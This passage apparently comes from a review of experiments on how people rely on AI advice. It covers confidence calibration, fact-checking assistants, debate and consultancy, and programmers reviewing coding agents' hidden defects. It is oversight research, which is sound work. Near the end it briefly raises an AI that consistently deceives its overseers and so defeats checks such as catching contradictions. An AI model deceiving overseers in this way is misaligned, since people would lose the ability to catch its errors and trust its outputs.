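In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) varied the stated confidence of a simulated AI. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence in it on a four-point scale, and then saw the AI's advice, given with high, medium or low confidence. They could then change their answer and rating, and they rated how useful the advice was. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone had been right about 26% of the time.

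Fregosi and colleagues called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The advice was calibrated on eight puzzles and miscalibrated on seven. It raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. Appropriate reliance scored 0.47 on the calibrated puzzles and 0.25 on the miscalibrated ones. Participants also rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful, at 2.21 out of 4 against 2.09. These ratings varied more with confidence level, averaging 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

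Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed that some of the advice was miscalibrated, although nobody had told them. A simpler explanation is that people follow confident advice more readily, so they gain when it is right and lose when it is wrong, without noticing any miscalibration. The small difference in usefulness could have arisen in the same way if more of the calibrated puzzles had high-confidence advice.

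When the confident advice was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer still kept it more often than they gave it up. Most of those who had started with a wrong answer also ended with a wrong answer when the advice was right but had a low-confidence label.

This use of "calibrated" differs from the statistical one. If an AI is statistically calibrated, one in ten of its 90% verdicts should be wrong, but Fregosi and colleagues would count a confident wrong verdict as miscalibrated. They varied something closer to discrimination, since their calibrated labels separate right advice from wrong. A reviewer that attached "95% confident" to every verdict could be perfectly calibrated, as Ruth was, without helping the bank's engineers tell which verdicts to reject. The bank therefore shouldn't expect a 20-point gain just from calibrating its reviewer. The two kinds of advice also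 came with different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may have affected the results.

Participants never said how likely they thought the AI was to be right. They did rate their confidence in their own answers, but the score for appropriate reliance is partly based on changes in those ratings. For example, if a participant and the AI agreed on the right answer from the start, the case counted as appropriate reliance only if the participant's confidence rose. Using this score to test whether confidence predicts reliance would therefore be circular.

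### When reliance changed and stated trust did not

An earlier study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), kept the AI's accuracy the same and changed only how confident it appeared. In the first of its two experiments, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the last.

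Participants practised on 10 photographs without learning the correct answers, filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI, and then judged 30 more. For each photograph, they answered, saw the AI's suggestion with a percentage beside it, and answered again.

The average rate of switching to the AI's suggestion was 40% in the underconfident group, 57% in the calibrated group and 70% in the overconfident group. Average trust in the AI's predictions was 4.99, 5.17 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. These differences were not statistically significant, nor were the differences in trust in its confidence scores or overall capability. Reliance therefore varied a great deal between groups, with no clear difference in stated trust. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the calibrated group, but by only 7.2 in the overconfident group and 6.5 in the underconfident group.

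Participants may have acted in line with their beliefs. Only about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the miscalibration, so most had no reason to discount the percentages. Someone who trusts two AIs equally and takes their percentages at face value will have a higher credence in an answer marked 80% than in one marked 60%, so it is reasonable for her to follow the first more often. Li and colleagues asked participants about their general trust before the main task but never asked for their credence in each suggestion. Their result shows that a trust questionnaire can miss a large change in reliance, though a question about each answer might have detected it.

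In the second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants during practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also received feedback on each practice answer and on the AI's overall accuracy. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem.

This did not solve the problem. People switched to the overconfident AI's suggestions 46% of the time, down from 70% in the first experiment. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly different from the earlier gain. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.22 to 4.42, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

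Participants had learned that the underconfident AI was right more often than its percentages suggested, which was a reason to follow it more. But their trust in its predictions fell from 4.99 to 4.42, without a clear change in reliance. Their switching rate was 45%, not significantly different from the rate in the first experiment. One possible explanation is that people adjusted the percentages upwards but also thought less of an AI that misreported its own accuracy, and the two effects cancelled out. Within the second experiment, participants who trusted the predictions less rejected more correct suggestions, but trust accounted for only about 12% of the variation.

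The table sets out what the three studies recorded about each kind of confidence.

| Task | AI's confidence | Confidence in the AI | Confidence in the person's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, travel and pictures | None displayed | Rated before each choice; predicted delegation | Self-confidence in the task only; predicted less delegation |
| Logic puzzles | High, medium or low; predicted acceptance | No question asked | Rated before and after advice; part of the reliance score |
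| City photographs | A percentage; predicted switching | General trust, rated once; a weak predictor at best | No question asked |

The AI's displayed confidence predicted what people did in both studies that varied it. Only in the study of grammar, travel and pictures did participants estimate the probability that the AI would be right, and their estimates were clearly related to how much they relied on it.

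### Changing the stakes but not the evidence

None of these studies varied the stakes, so they can't show whether people with the same belief act differently when more depends on the decision. Two other studies varied the stakes while keeping the questions and the AI the same.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. The low-stakes group was told that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if they made too many mistakes. The high-stakes group was told that the disease was life-threatening and that they needed higher accuracy to keep a £4.50 bonus. Everyone in fact received the larger bonus.

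The high-stakes group took longer over each decision with the AI and made more errors on the cases where it was wrong. Median trust in the AI, measured afterwards, was 3.38 in both groups. Johnson measured general trust and not the credence behind each diagnosis, so these results don't show that the stakes changed people's reliance while their beliefs stayed the same. The higher stakes may also have had little effect on how important the task seemed, since both groups gave its importance a median rating of 5 out of 5.

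The size of the bonus is also a poor test of whether people follow a decision threshold. Payment depended on overall accuracy, with both kinds of error counting equally, so a larger bonus did not change the threshold. Someone who cared only about the money should have chosen the more likely diagnosis in both groups. The story about a deadly disease might have shifted participants' thresholds, but the study gave no figures for how bad each error was.

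In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report an experiment in which 812 people could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong. Some participants could consult the AI and others couldn't. Within each group, some gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, while others had no money at stake.

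When money was at stake, people who could consult the AI did so on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when it wasn't, and gave right answers 17% of the time instead of 10%. Yet their average confidence in their answers barely changed, at 73.5 out of 100 compared with 75.9. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't ask how reliable people thought the AI was, so a change in that belief could still explain why they were more cautious about it.

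With these incentives, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with access to the AI declined only 2% of the time, which makes sense if they were about 74% sure of their answers, so they seem to have acted on their beliefs even though those beliefs were badly wrong. People without the AI had an average confidence of only 37.7 but declined just 21% of the time, so some of them must have answered when their stated confidence was below 50. Either they weren't following the threshold, or their stated confidence was not the probability they would have bet on.

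### Was belief idle, or badly measured?

Both explanations predict a weak relation between stated belief and action. Suppose an engineer's credence completely determines whether she approves a change, but the numbers she gives researchers are partly guesswork. Her numbers will then predict her approvals poorly, and anything else correlated with her real credence, such as the type of code, will seem to influence her approvals independently. This could partly explain why the type of question mattered so much in Biswas and colleagues' experiment.

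Researchers can get better reports by paying people for accuracy under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Biswas and colleagues offered a bonus for performance but describe no payment for accurate beliefs. If researchers pay for both reports and decisions, someone who will lose money if her approval turns out badly can insure herself by understating her credence. Researchers can avoid this by choosing at random, after the experiment, whether to pay for the report or the decision. If payment makes stated beliefs better predictors of choices, then at least part of the weak relationship between them was due to how beliefs were measured.

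The timing of questions about belief also matters. Li and colleagues asked about trust before the main task, during which it could have changed. Johnson asked afterwards, when people may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. Asking just before each choice avoids both problems but may change the choice. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments, and only the one with 812 people asked for confidence ratings. In that experiment, participants with no AI and no money at stake declined to answer 17% of the time, compared with 32% to 44% in the others. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing, and dropped it from later experiments. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed. A better test would ask a random half of the participants for their beliefs and compare their choices with those of the other half.

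A more direct approach would vary both the evidence and the ratio of loss to gain. Suppose researchers tell some engineers that a reviewer was right on 95 of its last 100 comparable verdicts, and tell others that it was right on 60. Each engineer decides whether to approve a change when a wrong approval loses as much as a right one gains, then when it loses 9 times as much, and then 99 times as much. The probability that the reviewer is right must exceed 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 respectively for approval to be worthwhile on average. An engineer who takes the record at face value should approve in the first two cases if she saw the record of 95, and only in the first if she saw the record of 60.

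If the better record leads engineers to approve more changes but doesn't raise their stated credences, the researchers have measured belief badly. If it raises their stated credences, even when accurate reports earn money, but doesn't change how often they approve, belief is probably not guiding reliance. If it raises both, but engineers approve just as often when a wrong approval loses 99 times as much, their beliefs are affecting what they do but they are ignoring the stakes.

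## People who evaluate AI answers with help

Most people can judge grammar questions, logic puzzles and city photographs to some extent without help. Scalable oversight concerns harder work, and researchers have tried several ways of helping people judge it. An AI assistant can look up evidence for the overseer, two AI systems can argue in front of her, or she can research an AI's answer herself. Experiments on these methods mostly measure whether people reach the right answer. A person may reach it because she formed a better belief about the work or because she followed the AI when it was right, and only some of the experiments produced enough data to tell which.

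### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether individual sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Specially trained fact-checkers determined the correct judgements by majority vote.

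The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old. Jain and colleagues trained it to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict, so it lay between 50% and 100%. This confidence was fairly well calibrated.

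The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help and 80.6% for their majority votes. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the assistant's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and sent the other sentences to people, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

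The routing rule relies on the assistant far more than any rater does. It accepts 1,638 of the assistant's verdicts without human review, and the reported figures imply that about 125 are wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because accuracy was close to its highest there. Choosing by accuracy gives equal weight to passing a false sentence and rejecting a true one. A company more concerned about passing false sentences might need a stricter rule for verdicts of "accurate" than for verdicts of "inaccurate". The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

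Next, they tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 hard sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They compared raters without help to nine groups who saw some of its output. *Search results* were its queries and the snippets they returned. *Evidence* was a list of word-for-word quotations with links, always shown with the search results. *Reasoning* explained what the evidence implied for each claim, and *judgements* were the assistant's verdicts. *Confidence* was given as a word and a number, such as "low (65%)". Eight groups saw different combinations of these. The ninth saw two full outputs without confidence. In one, the assistant argued that the sentence was accurate, and in the other, that it was inaccurate.

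Jain and colleagues defined under-reliance as how often a rater gave the wrong verdict when the assistant's was right. By this definition, even raters without help under-relied on the assistant, which they had never seen, because they were wrong on 28.7% of the hard sentences it got right. To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked whether raters with help did worse than raters without help on the sentences the assistant got wrong. This comparison accounts for the mistakes people would have made anyway, which the definition of under-reliance does not.

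Every verdict counts as either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so a rater who is wrong where the assistant is wrong has nearly always agreed with it. The table uses this to restate the results for three of the groups. The 55% is an estimate based on that group's overall accuracy.

| What raters saw | Agreed with the assistant when it was right | Agreed with the assistant when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
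|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 36.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 55% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and judgements agreed with it about 15 percentage points more often than unassisted raters did, whether it was right or wrong, so they got no better at telling its good verdicts from its bad ones. Raters who saw search results and evidence without the assistant's verdict agreed with it more often only where it was right, and this was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. These raters relied on the assistant's search but drew their own conclusions. Jain and colleagues note that the quoted evidence may have been sound even where the verdict was wrong.

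Telling raters how confident the assistant was did not protect them from its mistakes. On sentences the assistant judged wrongly, raters who saw only its judgements and confidence did worse than unassisted raters, even though its stated confidence on these sentences was never above 62%. The instructions had said that raters could think of this figure as the likelihood that the assistant's verdict was correct, so anyone who took it at face value had little reason to defer. Raters who saw the judgements alone did not do significantly worse than unassisted raters, but it would be unwise to attribute the difference to the confidence figure, because one of the displays without a significant effect had an estimated effect almost as large.

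The study measured agreement and accuracy but not belief, so we can't tell whether raters believed the wrong verdicts they adopted. Raters recorded their confidence on a four-point scale after each sentence, but Jain and colleagues did not use these ratings in their analysis. The ratings might show whether the assistant's reasoning convinced people or whether they went along with it while still in doubt. The laboratory should probably hide the reasoning if it convinced them, but if they were in doubt, the laboratory might do better to let them pass the sentence to someone else.

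The routing system reached 91.3% accuracy with majority votes from raters who saw the evidence, against 89.3% with unassisted raters. Part of this gain probably came from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round that tested both groups at the same time, the system reached 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without. By then, unassisted raters were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the hard sentences, seeing everything the assistant produced now reduced people's accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. An assistant that helps new overseers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

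### Judging a debate or questioning one adviser

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They normally choose the AI's side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

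Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review the early experiments before adding their own. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges in the same situation. But stronger consultants got judges to agree with them more often, which made the judges less accurate.

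In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on claims about COVID-19 with 68 judges in the United States, half of whom held mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical ones. Judges said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds of argument with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions, and then gave a new verdict and confidence rating. The researchers therefore recorded both beliefs and verdicts before and after the arguments.

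Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% under consultancy. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 under debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 under consultancy. Assigning 50% to every claim would score 0.25, so both groups started slightly worse than that baseline, and the judges ended slightly better than it after debate and much worse after consultancy.

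Consultancy damaged the judges' stated beliefs far more than their verdicts. It tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right, and a researcher who had recorded only their verdicts would have missed most of this effect. The effect also matters to anyone who uses a judge's confidence to decide which of her verdicts to review.

Rahman and colleagues don't report a reliance level, but we can calculate one from their figures for consultancy. In 223 sessions, the consultant argued against the judge's first answer. Judges switched to the consultant's answer 74.7% of the time when it was right and 50.7% of the time when it was wrong. The reliance level was therefore about 60%, although the consultant was right in only 37% of these disagreements. Judges distinguished good arguments from bad ones to some extent, since their scores for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance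 add up to 1.24, and deciding whether to switch by coin toss would give about 1. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but judges whose right answer was challenged gave it up slightly more often than they kept it.

Researchers can't calculate the same figure for debate, because one debater always defends the judge's first answer and the other attacks it, so she agrees with an AI whatever she decides. If she relies on anything, it is the assumption that the side with the better case is right. An experimenter could measure this reliance by sometimes giving the false side a much stronger debater and counting how often she is misled.

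The comparison between debate and consultancy was not randomised. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges' first answers in the debates were only slightly more accurate than the full group's first answers in consultancy, so they probably did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may well have been better at weighing arguments. Among sceptical judges, the difference in final accuracy (69.0% under debate and 64.3% under consultancy) could also be due to chance.

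In Carro and colleagues' experiments, each of the 507 human participants took part in only one session, so practice could not carry over. They judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as debater or consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition. Under consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although participants became more confident. The debate group started below chance, which left it more room to improve. The final figures differ by about 9 points, and with roughly a hundred people in each condition, this gap alone is weak evidence that debate is better.

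Carro and colleagues also used the judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to keep. In a larger group of people who had read debates, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Keeping only verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised this to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of them. A developer who applies such a rule turns stated beliefs into a policy about when to rely on a judge. The judges' confidence ratings were too high if read as probabilities, but they were still informative. They would not be enough for a release decision with a threshold of 0.99. Combining several judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

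When AI models judged the debates, debate improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic, because their AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew many of the facts in their experiment, so the models that began with high accuracy had little to gain from debate.

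They also let panels of AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. The bank in the earlier example therefore shouldn't treat agreement among three copies of its reviewer as three independent opinions. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, but those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

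### Researching the AI's answer

Overseers usually know which answer the AI gave and that the AI is right most of the time, so a consultant that argues for a random side is a poor model of most oversight. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this knowledge makes people worse judges. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

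Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who discussed hard questions with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But Recchia and colleagues found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants simply answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

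For example, suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions, and a person knows the answers to 20 of them, including 10 that the model gets wrong. By answering those 20 herself and deferring on the rest, she gets 70 right without assessing any of the model's answers. If a better model gets all 20 right, she adds nothing. The reanalysis thus gives a plausible explanation of the original result that doesn't depend on skill at oversight. It doesn't prove that people answered this way, because they may have talked longer when a question was harder or the model's first reply looked doubtful.

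The first experiment used questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for their first guess, discussed the question with a chatbot that is now long out of date, and then gave a final probability. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate. The chatbot's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

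People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversations, but the chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. The probability people gave to the chatbot's answer rose on average from about 0.53 to about 0.81, which was slightly higher than its accuracy warranted. They would still have scored better by following it more often, because they chose badly when to overrule it. Guo and colleagues described the same contradiction, but this study measured belief directly.

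The group that read arguments for both sides was more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. It was not significantly more accurate overall, and its Brier score was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329 for the group without the arguments. An overseer's main job is to catch the AI's errors, so someone who chose the method with the better Brier score might have chosen the worse one for oversight. Recchia and colleagues explain that the group without the arguments tended to defer with high confidence to a chatbot that was usually right, which produces a good score on average. The ranking might reverse if the AI were wrong more often.

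The second experiment was much more demanding. In it, 106 freelancers earned $17.50 a question for answering 48 questions on similar subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research for each, or about 16 hours in all. They gave one probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, a second after reading it, and a third after their research. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

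People with GPT-4's research questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them and 75% for GPT-4's own answers. The poor result was not simply due to useless questions, because experts thought that where GPT-4 was wrong, at least one of its questions was likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. They had already given a probability after reading the answer and before starting their research, so reading it doesn't fully explain the increase. The odds they gave to the correct answer also roughly doubled on average. Both can be true because GPT-4 was right on three quarters of the questions, so more confidence in its answers brought people closer to the truth on most questions and further from it on the rest. An average over all the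 questions would therefore make the research look successful.

Confirmation bias could explain this pattern, and so could a lack of good evidence. A non-expert who looks up a point of contract law may find several pages that seem to support a wrong answer and none that clearly refutes it. Her growing confidence would then be a reasonable response to misleading search results. Whichever explanation is right, the rise in confidence shows that research didn't protect people from the AI's errors.

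### Simple deference as a benchmark

*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version of the study, recommends testing whether an oversight method outperforms simple deference (always giving the AI's answer) and whether performance holds up as questions become harder and AI systems more capable. Recchia and colleagues add that their disappointing results apply only to the simple methods they tested and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

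Deference, the policy of copying the AI's answer, is a useful comparison because it requires no judgement. If people with an elaborate method do no better than people who defer, the method hasn't made their decisions more accurate than copying would. Deference is one of the two options in Guo and colleagues' rational baseline. It is a rule about what to do with the AI's answer, so a person can follow it whatever she believes.

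Suppose three people always give the same answer as an AI that is right 75% of the time. All three rely on the AI completely, so they are also right 75% of the time. But the first person puts the probability that each answer is right at 0.51, the second at 0.75 and the third at 0.99. Their Brier scores are 0.245, 0.188 and 0.245, so the first and third score the same even though the third is far more confident in the AI. Always deferring to the AI doesn't determine how confident a person is in its answers, so deference has no single Brier score to compare with a judge's.

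A comparable benchmark for belief would assign each of the AI's answers a probability equal to the AI's known accuracy, in this case 0.75. This would give a Brier score of 0.188, so a judge with a worse score would have done better to use that probability for every answer. An oversight method could beat one benchmark but not the other. For example, a debate might improve people's Brier score only by making them more confident in verdicts they would have reached anyway.

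The table compares deference with what people achieved with help, and shows which experiments recorded their beliefs.

| Task | Accuracy of always deferring | Accuracy of people with help | Were beliefs recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard sentences, with search results and evidence | 60.5% | 73.3% | Yes, but left out of the analysis |
| COVID-19 claims, with a consultant | 49% | 60.0% | Before and after |
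| Questions discussed with a chatbot | 75% | 71% | Before and after |
| Questions researched online | 75% | 73–74% | At three points |

People did better than they would have by always deferring to the AI only in the experiments where the AI was often wrong. Jain and colleagues had selected sentences their assistant was unsure about, and Rahman and colleagues had assigned the consultant's side at random. The judges of COVID-19 claims did 11 points better than deference would have, even though the consultant made them slightly less accurate than before. A method can therefore look good by this standard because the experimenters' choices made the AI wrong often. The comparison is most informative when the AI picks its own answers, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. It also helps to report how accurate people were before they had any help.

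Always deferring to an AI also becomes harder to beat as the AI improves. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a person who wrongly overrules it twice in a hundred cases is less accurate than if she always deferred, even if she catches all its errors. Her employer might still be right to keep her, because the errors she catches might be far worse than those she makes. Researchers should therefore compare payoffs as well as accuracy, and include the option of not acting. In the earlier release decision, for instance, holding everything was better than always deferring to the reviewer.

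Average accuracy is also a poor guide if an AI might deceive its overseers about the few things that matter most, because judges who always defer to the AI catch none of these deceptions. Studies should report judges' accuracy separately for cases where the AI is wrong, and by that measure Recchia and colleagues' two-sided arguments did help. However, many of the successful judges had caught the chatbot contradicting itself, and the researchers warn that this would not work against an AI that deceived consistently.

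### When nothing follows from the verdict

In most of these experiments, the researchers only compared a judge's verdict with the correct answer, and nobody acted on the verdict. If relying on a claim means acting or planning on the assumption that it is true, it isn't clear that giving such a verdict counts as reliance.

Recchia and colleagues treated participants' stated probabilities as their final answers. They counted an answer as correct if the participant gave the correct option a probability above 50%, and in the second experiment they gave half credit for exactly 50%. This is a legitimate way to score answers, but it means the experiments measured belief and inferred reliance from it, so they could not have detected a participant who doubted the AI and followed it anyway.

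Jain and colleagues' raters chose a label, and Rahman and colleagues' judges chose "true" or "false" and rated their confidence. Choosing a label is an action, so a philosopher who thinks that reliance consists in action could count it as reliance. On Alonso's theory, whether it counts depends on the person's ends. A rater who wants to label the sentence correctly and bases her label on the assistant's verdict relies on that verdict, because a wrong verdict would defeat her purpose. A rater who only wants to finish and collect her hourly pay can copy the same verdict, which serves her equally well whether it is right or wrong. She relies on the assistant to save her time but not to be correct. The label alone doesn't show which kind of rater chose it.

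In real use, other people would depend on her label. Jain and colleagues hope to use such verdicts to train, evaluate and monitor AI models. A developer who trains a model on the labels relies on the raters, and therefore on whatever the raters relied on, even if a rater didn't care whether she was right. The developer needs to know how often the assistant causes wrong labels, and the experiment measures this well enough.

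But a verdict of "true" or "false" shows only which answer an overseer thinks is more likely, which reveals little about what she would do when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a rater thinks a sentence has a 0.7 probability of being accurate, and the assistant's reasoning raises this to 0.85. She labels the sentence "accurate" in both cases, so the experiment records no effect. If publishing a false sentence does four times as much harm as publishing a true one does good, she should publish only when the probability is above 0.8. The reasoning would then change her decision from holding the sentence to publishing it. An argument that moves her from 0.45 to 0.55 would reverse her label, but she should still not publish.

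Two of the studies did pay people for accuracy. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among raters working without the assistant, those offered the bonus scored 67.1% on the hard sentences that the assistant got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those not offered it. But the bonus did not stop the assistant's reasoning and judgements from misleading people. Recchia and colleagues added a bonus of $15 for most correct answers partway through their second experiment, and accuracy stayed close to 75%. They changed the instructions at the same time, so the effect of the bonus can't be separated from the effect of the new instructions. As in Johnson's experiment, both bonuses treated every error alike, so they gave people no reason to demand more certainty before calling an answer correct.

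An experiment with real consequences would need to let raters act on their verdicts and make some mistakes more harmful than others. Researchers can't ethically let participants publish false medical advice, but they could make the next participant's payment depend on the rater's decisions. Suppose a rater chooses which sentences to pass on as study notes, and the next participant takes a quiz using only those notes. That participant starts with some money, gains a little for each true sentence in the notes and loses four times as much for each false one. The rater could pass a sentence on, withhold it, or spend unpaid time checking it. Some raters would also state their credences.

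Comparing the credences with these decisions would help show whether the assistant's reasoning misleads people by changing their beliefs or in some other way, such as by making them less willing to check. Researchers could also find out how many raters would label a sentence "accurate" but not risk a stranger's money on it.

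## People who review the work of coding agents

A rater who labels a sentence can only agree or disagree with the AI, but a programmer who reviews the work of a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits code by itself) can also read and run the code, question the agent and fix mistakes. Researchers can therefore observe much more of what the programmer does before accepting the work.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent wrote one function per task, and the code had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it over. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the checks fail in two, and had a *silent defect*, which the checks did not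 detect, in the other two. Participants could find a silent defect only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or trying their own examples.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. Eleven or twelve people faced each defect. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements.

| What the function had to do | Silent defect | Fixed by | Mean confidence |
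|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 25% | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separated "HIIT" from "hiit" when sorting | 50% | 3.83 |
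| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

The detection rate varied almost tenfold between tasks, while average confidence stayed close to 4. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, so a manager who saw only these ratings would have had little idea which code to doubt.

This confidence may have been reasonable at first, because participants probably expected far fewer hidden faults than there were. Half of the code that passed the checks straight away had one. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of hidden faults, up from 28%, but their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

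### Checks that could not have found the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she evaluated the work. *Behavioural oversight* is what she visibly does to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as running examples or rereading the requirements. *Effective oversight* is finding and fixing the planted defect.

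The measure of effective oversight depends on the outcome, so it has the same weakness as outcome-based definitions of appropriate reliance. Someone who chooses sensible tests but happens to miss the defect scores the same as someone who tests nothing. The measure also does not cover how people treat correct code, so it would not penalise someone who distrusted the agent so much that she rewrote everything.

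Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence about whether they had fixed a defect. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed it. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough. People also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but they must have spent some of the extra time repairing it.

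The study follows each of the 71 cases from the first check to the final code. In six cases, the participant ran only the compulsory checks. In 23, the participant added a generic check, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its work. In five more, the participant tested for a plausible problem that was not the one in the code. So in 34 cases, nearly half, nothing the participant did could have exposed the defect.

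In 35 cases, participants produced evidence of the defect. They overlooked what it meant in five of these, failed to complete the repair in four, and fixed the defect in the other 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

A sensible test can easily miss a bug, as the function that ignored refunds shows. A participant might enter a cancelled charge, see the correct total and conclude that the function handled exceptions properly. Entering a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would have exposed the bug, because the total would have been 50 instead of 0.

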